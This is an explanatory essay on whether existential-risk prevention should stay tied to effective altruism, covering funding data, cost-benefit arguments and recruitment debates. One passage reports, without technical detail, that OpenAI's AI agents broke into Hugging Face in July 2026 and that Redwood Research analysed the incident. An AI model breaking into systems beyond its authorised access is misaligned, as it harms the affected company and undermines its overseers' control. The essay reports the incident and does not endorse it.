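# Existential risk prevention and effective altruism: one movement or many, and where to raise the money

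## What existential risk and effective altruism are, and how they became linked

Existential risk prevention aims to lower the chance of human extinction, or of a disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The hazards include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement that began around 2009 to 2011. Its members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, then act on the answer. Many of them concluded that preventing extinction is among the best things a person can do. The movement's philosophers, graduates and donors then supplied much of the argument, staff and money for this work, especially the work on AI.

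People who want to prevent catastrophes may gain from effective altruism's donors but lose from its reputation, so they have a practical reason to ask whether existential risk prevention and effective altruism should stay so close. It helps to distinguish the two ideas before examining the ties between them.

### Five ideas that a person can hold separately

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in 2002: a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In 2013 he reworded it as a threat of *premature* extinction, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for *desirable* future development. The definition includes some outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent tyranny that kept everyone in misery. It excludes a nuclear war that killed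 billions, provided the survivors could rebuild. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgement, because people who disagree about what a good future looks like will disagree about which outcomes ruin it.

A person can take existential risk seriously without sympathising with EA. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist and advocate of degrowth (the view that rich economies should stop pursuing growth for its own sake), did so in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). He assumed that engineers could already make a superintelligent machine pursue its assigned goals, and asked what would happen if competing firms used such machines in a barely regulated market. He argued that competition would favour the firms that kept most of their earnings. Wages would fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to nothing if machines were cheaper.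 Payments to the owners of capital would also shrink towards zero, so even the rich would lose. Pueyo complained that researchers treated a political problem as a technical one, and he proposed redistribution and a smaller economy.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and humanity recovered. A health official who stockpiles vaccines against another such pandemic is working on global catastrophic risk, even if the official has no opinion about extinction.

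William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism (EA), told Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that EA means taking the world's big problems seriously, asking how to do the most good with one's time or money, and then doing it. He added that people confuse this with utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Cari Tuna, one of the largest donors to EA causes, told Forbes India that she compares problems by importance (how many people a problem affects), neglectedness (how few others work on it) and tractability (whether a donor could make progress). Preventing extinction scores well on importance and, at least until recently, on neglectedness, but EA's method doesn't guarantee that it ranks first. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, spent most of his years there on global health.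 In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled at first doubting whether work on AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. A longtermist who thinks extinction very unlikely could spend a career drafting constitutions meant to last for centuries instead of trying to prevent extinction.

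The rationalist community formed online among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for about two decades that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill them all. Its members try to reason carefully from evidence and probabilities. According to AFP's explainer in The Standard, the community overlaps heavily with EA in membership and ideas, including the belief that preventing extinction should be a top priority. But a professional forecaster can adopt the community's way of reasoning with probabilities without giving any money away.

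### A field, a movement, a brand and a funder

Arguments about EA often go wrong because people use one name for a field, a movement, a brand and a funder. A field is the set of people and institutions working on one problem, whatever their reasons or allegiances. AI safety is a field, and the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States belong to it as much as any EA group does. A movement is a group of people who share an identity and aims and act together to advance those aims. EA fits that description only loosely. It has no leader or spokesperson, and Shanil Wijesinghe, who attended its New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that it was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". A brand is a name together with what outsiders think of it, and a funder is whoever pays for the work.

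Coefficient Giving shows that a funder can support the EA movement while keeping its distance from the brand. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Berger told Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the EA label "has a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the EA world. In the same answer he said that Coefficient pays for much of EA's infrastructure. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to the research laboratory Redwood Research. When OpenAI wanted outside experts to analyse how its AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, it called on Redwood, which it could do without taking any view on effective altruism.

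### The five links

Moral argument, recruitment, control of the agenda, reputation and money link existential risk prevention to EA, and any one of these links can be cut while keeping the other four.

EA offers the moral argument as its reason for doing the work. Berger told Smith that Coefficient's early interest in AI was a bet on an outcome with "a low probability" but very large stakes. A laboratory could drop this reasoning, argue as an aviation regulator would that the public does not want to die in accidents, and could still keep the same donors and employees.

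Recruitment is how people enter the field. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers, began as a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. According to Berger's letter, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme, $250,000, in 2019, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Such a programme could recruit from engineering departments instead of EA groups and still receive the same grants.

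Donors can keep giving money while handing over some control of the agenda, which is the power to decide which risks and projects get attention. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of money for AI safety, often relies on expert panels and on regranting, in which other people receive a budget to give away. How much control donors give up this way depends on who sits on the panels.

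A reputational link to EA is hard to end because it depends partly on outsiders. An organisation can stop using the name whenever it chooses, but people may associate it with EA for years afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that he is not part of EA, but journalists still connect him with it. AFP's explainer in The Standard notes that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the EA charity evaluator GiveWell, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister.

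A government could take over the salaries at a safety laboratory while its researchers all remained committed effective altruists, though this would be expensive. Berger told Smith that infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Funders also influence the agenda, because they set some of the priorities when they choose grants. The links can therefore be broken separately, though breaking one may weaken another.

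### How the links formed

Concern about extinction is older than EA. Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, points out that the computing pioneer Alan Turing warned of machines displacing their makers in the 1950s, when scientists were also organising against nuclear war. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute followed in 2000, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012.

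EA began with a focus on global poverty. Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that did the most good per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement turned towards AI as its philosophers took up longtermism and its members mixed with the rationalists. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of an Economist editorial, describes this mixing.

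Large grants arrived in the mid-2010s. Forbes India reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and that their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017. According to GiveWell (2017), their grantmaker started as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017.

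In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which took away a major donor, its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and badly damaged the movement's name.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it said it changed its name because it now works with many donors, and that its mission and values were unchanged.

The political dispute began in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who feared a catastrophe, and an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reported that Pentagon accounts had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that a memo attacking the movement was circulating in the White House.

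### Where effective altruism's money goes

The critics of that autumn treated EA and the AI safety cause as nearly the same thing. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, disagreed. He granted that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but told AFP that global health and development "gets much more money than AI" and has for many years (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

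The best check on this is *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Lucas Moore, who works at Giving What We Can, collects figures from more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money along EA lines. He estimates that they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion the year before, with about 50% going to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risk and 10% to animal welfare. The amounts below are his rounded shares multiplied by his rounded totals, and GiveWell's figure excludes the money it received from Coefficient.

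| Who moved the money in 2025 | Total | Global health | Global catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | $350m | $500m |
| GiveWell | $490m | $490m | none |
| All the others | $490m | $200m | $100m |
| Together | about $2,000m | about $1,040m | about $600m |

Robinson is right for 2025. AI received less than $600 million, because the total for catastrophic risk also includes pandemics and other hazards. It received more than $351 million, the amount Coefficient alone committed to AI safety, security and field-building that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Health therefore received between 1.7 and 3 times as much as AI.

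Health leads only when GiveWell is included. Without GiveWell, health falls to about $550 million, slightly less than catastrophic risk. Coefficient, the largest funder, gave more to catastrophic risk than to health. GiveWell's total roughly doubled in a year when the United States and other governments cut foreign aid. The cuts may have influenced some donors, but Moore is unsure how much they contributed and expects the growth to continue.

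Moore's percentages are rough. He calculated them with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using a spreadsheet that is not public, and several organisations sent him no figures. One of these was the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the AI total is probably a little low. His estimates are fairly close to the numbers Coefficient has published. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals together at over $400 million, while Moore's percentages imply about $450 million.

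Public grant databases are a worse guide. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up several of them and concluded that EA funding was shrinking, then withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied missing figures. One reader noted that Coefficient's database might lack as much as half of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. Counting only published grants makes health's lead look bigger than it is. A harder problem, raised by another reader, is that many donors outside the movement support the same charities, and nobody has a clear rule for which of them count as EA funders.

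Robinson's "for many years" is also accurate, at least for the biggest donors. Forbes India found that the largest share of the more than $4 billion Tuna and Moskovitz had given by late 2025 went to global health, including $308 million to the Malaria Consortium. That is nearly twice the $168 million Coefficient committed to AI in all of 2024.

The claim looks much weaker for 2026. In March Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI funding might not rise dramatically during the year, but by the autumn it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI, including $352 million in August alone. It had also put more than $150 million into biosecurity, and it expected to give away about $2 billion in all. If everything left over went to global health, and GiveWell and the smaller organisations repeated their 2025 totals, health would receive about $1.5 billion, compared with over $1 billion for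 AI. That is more, but hardly "much more", and the real gap would be narrower unless GiveWell has another year of very fast growth, because farm animals and other causes will take some of the remainder. Some of the AI commitments will be paid out over two or three years, so these figures slightly overstate AI's share of 2026 spending. Even so, Coefficient's AI commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years.

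## Whether the case for preventing catastrophe depends on effective altruist ethics

Moral argument looks like the easiest of the five links to cut, because nobody needs a theory about future generations to object to being killed. Scott Alexander (2022), a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in EA, made this point in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, which he posted on EA's online forum. EA members often introduced AI risk by asking people whether they should value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Alexander thought this an odd way to raise something that could kill the listener. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so anyone under about 50 had a personal reason to worry. Philosophers who are longtermists should say so, he wrote, but with other people he preferred to start from the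 danger. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took the same view in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

In August 2022 another forum post, *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*, went further and proposed a separate movement against extinction. Its author, a co-founder of the EA group at Microsoft, admitted worrying about these risks mainly out of fear for family, friends and self. The post argued that the joint movement was putting off both people who wanted to survive but had no interest in moral philosophy and people who wanted to help the poor but found the talk of AI bizarre. The Microsoft group's talks were about charities with measured results, and the author feared that listeners who later looked up EA would feel tricked.

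Put together, the argument for separation runs like this:

1. A disaster that kills most people now alive is likely enough to matter.
2. Some measures would lower that chance at a reasonable cost.
3. Ordinary concern for living people justifies such measures.

If all three are true, nobody has to accept EA or longtermism to support the measures. The argument works well for government spending. It is much weaker as advice to a donor choosing between charities, and it leaves out some harms that longtermists care about.

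### How likely a disaster is

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley take their main estimates from Toby Ord of Giving What We Can. Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one is therefore 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

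Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least five billion people, out of a world population of under nine billion. On these numbers, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord belongs to the movement, so a sceptic could reply that the argument still relies on EA's forecasts, even if it doesn't rely on EA's ethics. Some estimates from outside the movement are also high. In a 2022 survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. But Shulman and Thornley admit that in an earlier survey, small differences in wording changed researchers' answers implausibly. AI is the least certain of the three risks, and it accounts for more than half of the total.

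The size of the risk matters more to someone who counts only living people than to a longtermist. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that a one-in-a-thousand risk from AI over 30 years would still be a top priority for a longtermist, because so many future lives depend on it. The priority is much less clear for someone who discounts the future at 5% a year. Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* that he would work on these risks even without counting huge numbers of future people, because he thinks the risks are very big and very neglected. He was less sure he would if they were very small.

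A person can also accept the danger and reject the usual remedies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, which we already have other reasons to reduce, so we need to spend little on scenarios in which a superintelligent machine takes over. The paper notes that the last step is open to dispute. Even if it holds, it changes which measures people should fund, but they would still have reason to fund some.

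### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley both had ties to effective altruism. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also published a leading defence of longtermism. But their calculation uses the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road-safety and pollution rules, and makes no use of longtermism.

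The method depends on the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a typical person would pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 such people would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Agencies mostly estimate the figure from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs.

| Step | Working | Result |
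|---|---|---|
| Cost over ten years | about $300bn for pandemic defences, $10bn for nuclear measures, $10bn for AI, plus a margin | $400bn |
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | the authors' judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
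| Value if it comes after ten years | ÷ 1.07 to the tenth power | $646bn |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | × 80% | $517bn |

The benefits exceed the costs even in the last row, which excludes foreigners and Americans not yet born. Most of the inputs are cautious. The calculation values a life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, rather than its main figure of $11.8 million. It also uses a 7% discount rate, the highest that the government's regulatory office uses. With the higher value of life, a 3% rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

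The weak input is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across a huge number of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence about each measure. With their other cautious inputs unchanged, the package would break even at a cut of about 0.06 points. Whether a 0.1-point cut is plausible also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If it is 1.85% a decade, the measures have to remove about a twentieth of it, but if Ord's figures are ten times too high, they have to remove more than half, which is much harder to believe.

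The case for the pandemic part of the package doesn't depend on these guesses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This is the strongest part of the case because Covid-sized pandemics have happened about once a century, so nobody has to forecast an unprecedented disaster. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but AI accounts for only a small share of the package's cost. At the same cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI breaks even if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

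Economists who leave out future generations get similar answers. Charles Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Most scenarios modeled in his paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even with no weight on future generations.

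These results depend on the dollar value assigned to a life. The American judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion when he asked whether a particle collider was worth its tiny risk of destroying the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, he valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future lives. Shulman and Thornley's lowest value for a life is 140 times as large as Posner's, though both come from willingness to pay to avoid small risks. At Posner's value, their package would fail a cost-benefit test by a wide margin. An American agency has good reason to use the American government's figure, but a poorer country that did the same calculation with its own figure would get a different answer.

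### Where cost-benefit analysis stops

The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, far less than even a government that ignored future generations should spend. But such a government's spending should have a limit. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, for example, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, though a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

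A government that regarded the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would do more than cost-benefit analysis supports. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, or keep colonies of people isolated underground so that they could rebuild after a catastrophe. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think voters would not accept this, and they argue that longtermists should ask governments only for what cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern.

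They also claim that longtermists would lose little by this, because the cheapest measures remove most of the risk and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Making laboratories safer, if it halves the chance of an outbreak, lowers the combined risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratory improvements lower it by only a quarter of a point. The logic is sound, but the numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how quickly the returns fall in practice.

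The longtermist argument is not the only one that demands too much. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats irreversible ruin as an infinite harm, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every possible benefit. Someone with no interest in EA can hold this view, and it would justify even heavier burdens on the living than longtermism does.

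### What a donor should pay

A government can fund every programme that passes the test, but a donor has a fixed sum and wants the best use of it. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland therefore compared the cost of saving one living person in different ways. He assumed that spending $100 million a year on AI for 30 years would remove 1% of a 10% risk. That is $3 billion to save eight million people in expectation, or $375 each. He estimated $1,250 a life for preventing nuclear war and $1,000 for preventing pandemics, against $4,500 for the charities GiveWell recommends. Animal charities came to $450 for an equivalent amount of good, on a very rough conversion between species.

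Lifland read the estimates as roughly level, even though AI safety appears to come out ahead, because each could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. For example, his source for pandemics implied a cost of $104,000 a life, but he noted that this was conservative and chose a figure about a hundred times lower. He assumed he was using the same tractability for nuclear war, but made it only ten times better than the source. Treating both the same way would have lowered the nuclear war figure to $125 a life.

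Gregory Lewis's example in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* is less favourable to the donor. Spending $1 billion to cut one year's extinction risk from 0.0001 to 0.000099 would cost roughly $130,000 per living person saved. Lewis adds that if only people alive today count, the same protection is worth less in ten years, because some of them will have died and their replacements count for little.

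The cost of saving a life also rises as the cheap opportunities run out. One reader told Lifland that the first billion dollars probably bought a lot of safety, but that once tens of billions more had been spent, additional money might do 10 to 100 times less good. Applying that to his AI estimate gives a cost of $3,750 to $37,500 per life, so bed nets could easily save more lives per dollar. This matters more now than when Lifland wrote, because Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are growing so fast.

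Alexander replied that ordinary people don't use such calculations to choose between bigger cages for chickens and saving everyone they love. He is right about how people think, but Lifland's worry was about honesty. A recruiter who says only "you might die" leaves out part of the reason for doing this work. Someone who gives up a career for it should know that the case for it being the *best* use of their time may depend on the value of future people.

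Some ordinary moral views would settle the donor's choice without adding up lives. One is contractualism, the theory that we should act in ways we could justify to each person affected. Rethink Priorities, a research group, concluded that contractualists should generally help very poor people now rather than protect future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. On this view, a child who will probably die without treatment has a stronger claim to help than any one of eight billion people whose risk would fall by a millionth.

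### One chance in a million

A commenter on the August 2022 post worked out what one AI safety researcher could expect to achieve. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of ending the world this century, the whole field cuts that risk by a tenth, and one researcher does a ten-thousandth of the field's work:

10% × 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

A research career with a one-in-a-million chance of saving all of roughly seven billion people saves about 7,000 lives in expectation, but it improves the researcher's own chance of survival by only one in a million. The commenter reckoned that 20 minutes of moderate exercise improves it by more, and would want odds 10,000 times better before taking the job for selfish reasons.

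Caring about family as well barely changes the answer. A researcher with 20 loved ones saves 20 millionths of a life among them. A patriot who cares only about 330 million Americans saves 330 lives, which is plenty of reason to take the job. So the work makes sense both for altruists and for people with a strong sense of duty to their country. A purely selfish person would need a salary. The August post suggested attracting talent with money and status, but somebody less selfish would probably have to provide the money.

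Voters are in a different position, because a government can make everyone contribute. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $1,200 per American and gives each, on average, protection worth about $1,960, so a selfish voter should favour it. Few voters will do this sum, and they don't need to. The August post's author answered the commenter with the example of screening wastewater for new pathogens. Most people will support it because they are afraid of pandemics. They can do so without changing career or believing that one person's support will decide the matter.

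Somebody still has to do the campaigning. Shulman and Thornley write that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", since campaigners bear much of the burden and get a tiny share of the benefit. They suggest that longtermists are well suited to the job. But other public-spirited people could do it too. Scientists and activists have already made climate change a priority for governments, as noted in the August post.

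### MacAskill's reply

In the comments on Alexander's post, William MacAskill agreed that the world should do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thought any agreement between people who care about the present and people who care about the long run was fragile, because more money or new evidence could end it. He argued that a movement should promote its goals, since the best ways to achieve them may change.

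He gave two examples. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to swap beef for chicken, which can be worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many kept opposing it even though it is one of the best clean technologies available.

MacAskill thought that leading with existential risk could go wrong in three ways. People might neglect other threats to a good future, such as an AI that obeys its makers and is used to entrench bad values. They might hear how powerful AI could be, decide that the benefits to themselves outweigh the danger, and try to speed up its development. Or AI progress might slow for a decade, and then the recruits would move on to other things and the people who had warned of the danger would lose credibility.

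The slowdown had not arrived by the autumn of 2026, when the head of Anthropic was calling for one. The worry about speeding up has proved better founded. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked what people alive today should want if they cared only about their own lives. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk of universal death below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. When he allowed for further safety research, Bostrom usually found it worth delaying the launch by a few years at most.

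Other models that leave longtermism aside give very different cut-offs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the highest acceptable risk at 0.28% when the benefit is economic growth of 30% a year. In Jones's slides the figure is 33% for people who get steady satisfaction from each percentage rise in income, and 2% or less for people who soon have all the goods they want. If AI also halves death rates, the figure rises to 25% even for some of the second group, because they would accept much more risk for a longer life than for more goods.

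Concern for living people supports safety research fairly reliably, but whether it supports slowing AI down depends on what one expects from medicine. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the accelerationism he found in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he was examining one moral view and did not endorse it overall. Concern only for living people is also narrower than most people's moral views. Parents who want their grandchildren to have children care about people who don't exist yet, and they can do so without giving someone in the year 30,000 the same weight as themselves.

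MacAskill's rule doesn't count against a separate movement for people whose actual goal is survival, because campaigning against extinction promotes that goal. His warning applies to longtermists who would use survival as a more popular way to promote something else. MacAskill himself wanted to promote both ideas and see how each caught on, partly because he read message tests as showing similar reactions to the two.

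### Where the aims part

Alexander believed that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagree in practice. Recovery from near-extinction is one place where they do. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a disaster that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. In a world of eight billion, the last 1% is 80 million people, so someone who counts only the living will care far more about preventing the first 7.92 billion deaths. Parfit thought the last step was much the worst, because it also ends every later generation, as *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains. (Equal concern for future generations may not settle the matter either. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that under standard population models it need not put extinction first.)

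The practical dispute is over refuges, where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save hardly anyone now alive, so they are hard to justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley would justify the spending by citizens' moral concern: if Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually. They don't show that Americans would give that much, but they cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences. By contrast, Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear existential catastrophe, so someone who cares about people now alive has more reason than a longtermist to make nuclear weapons a high priority.

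Bad values could become permanent without anyone dying. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule forever, starting next year, people alive today would have good reason to resist, even without a philosophical argument. But if the arrangement suited everyone now alive and harmed only their descendants, concern for the living would give no reason to object. MacAskill thinks a large part of the future's expected value could be lost through this kind of lock-in, and a campaign that only warned people they might die would not address it.

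Digital minds are harder still to include. These would be computer programs that have experiences, and people could one day create and mistreat them in enormous numbers. Bostrom put them on a list of "arcane" subjects and left them out of his calculation. One commenter on Alexander's post cited simulated suffering as a harm that people with short horizons would discount heavily or ignore. Concern for digital minds doesn't strictly require longtermism, because they might exist within a few years, and anyone who already worries about farm animals could worry about them too. But a movement of people trying to save their own lives would have little reason to fund work on protecting digital minds, so supporters of that work would have to raise money elsewhere.

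## What a shared movement gives to recruitment and coordination

People can want to prevent a catastrophe without accepting EA's ethics, but somebody still has to find them, persuade them to work on the problem and help them work together. Defenders of the link between existential risk prevention and EA think a shared movement does this better than a single-issue campaign could. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya explains that funders care so much about recruitment because someone who brings an equally talented friend into the field for life nearly doubles what they could have achieved alone. Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of recruitment, and the team gave away over $150 million in 2025.

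### What members get from belonging to one movement

A movement with several causes can attract people before they are interested in the risk they end up working on. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance, might never have come across a club devoted to AI. Brewer found the careers advice group 80,000 Hours while searching online for job ideas, then joined the EA group at Oxford, made friends there who worried about AI, and became interested by arguing with them.

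Membership also helps strangers trust each other. An employer in AI safety can't easily tell whether an applicant cares about the danger or just wants an interesting job. Someone who has given away a tenth of their income for years has shown some commitment, and mutual friends can vouch for them. Max Nadeau went to California for a retreat on catastrophic risks, expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching post on a machine-learning course at Redwood Research, so he stayed six weeks, and the post led to an internship. Without such contacts, employers would have to rely more on formal qualifications and long trials. But hiring this way favours people with the right friends, and shared membership can lead people to trust the wrong person, as many members trusted Bankman-Fried.

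Members also learn the same methods. They estimate probabilities, ask how many people a problem affects, and compare very different projects by the good each is likely to do. Two members who have never met can therefore argue about a grant without first agreeing on how to judge it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood told MacAskill that safety researchers need this kind of common ground to collaborate well, as MacAskill (2025) reports in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person.)

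Finally, a movement organised around the question of how to do the most good can change its answer. EA began with poverty and later turned to AI, which a charity founded to buy bed nets would have had no reason to do.

### Starting with the danger instead of the philosophy

Claire Zabel (2023) argued in *EA and Longtermism* that recruiters who cared mainly about existential risk should talk more about the risks and less about EA and longtermism. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment to grow the longtermist part of EA, but she was giving her own view. She wrote the memo in July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, so she wasn't reacting to that scandal.

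Zabel thought EA's message was demanding. People had to use reasoning, mathematics and evidence to help others as much as possible, including beings they felt no attachment to. To accept longtermism, they also had to care about beings who might live very far away in time and space. She worried that this put off capable people who found it too utilitarian or too philosophical, or who didn't like the style. She meant people who would nod along at an introductory talk and then take a job that excited them more, not those who reject EA outright.

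She wanted recruiters to tell such people that a few groups were being reckless with technology, that they and everyone they loved might die as a result, and that trying to stop it was noble. To test the idea, she imagined EA members waking up with no memory of how they had come to work on existential risk, then hearing that the danger might be close. She doubted that they would recruit others by teaching them EA first. That approach had made more sense ten years earlier, when the danger seemed remote. Since then AI had advanced quickly, more credible people had issued warnings, and Covid-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a pandemic.

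Zabel also thought that combining the causes created friction, because some people want to discuss whether insects have feelings while others need to look respectable to officials in Washington. Newcomers who saw EA as an accessible way to be a good person could be disappointed to find it focused on elites. She was also uneasy about whether recruiters were being honest when they introduced people to a broad movement but expected them to end up in a narrow part of it.

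She suspected that members overrated EA's appeal because it had worked on them, it attracted people whose company they enjoyed, and some of them owed their standing to being good at philosophy. But she asked only for a medium-sized shift of effort, for a few years, towards courses, videos, retreats and conversations about the risks themselves. She wanted EA recruitment to stay strong, and she was unsure about building a separate "Existential Risk Forum", since forums work best when everyone uses the same one.

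In her view, the strongest counterargument was that she knew relatively few people who had started working full-time on AI or biosecurity because of the risks alone, though by 2023 she thought this was changing. She also conceded that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work had come through EA, even after accounting for how much recruiters had relied on it. Others had come through the rationalist community.

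Several readers objected. Ollie Base, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggested that if EA had stopped teaching its principles in the early 2010s and simply told people to give to very effective charities, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. Base said he posted partly to set an example, because people have an incentive not to disagree with funders. Jelle Donders, like MacAskill, worried that people who joined only to prevent extinction might not move on when priorities changed. Donders also feared that a movement with one cause would become dogmatic.

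These are good reasons for some people to keep comparing causes, especially those who decide where money goes. They matter less for everyone else. For example, an engineer who protects a laboratory's computers from thieves doesn't need to be ready to switch to working on malaria.

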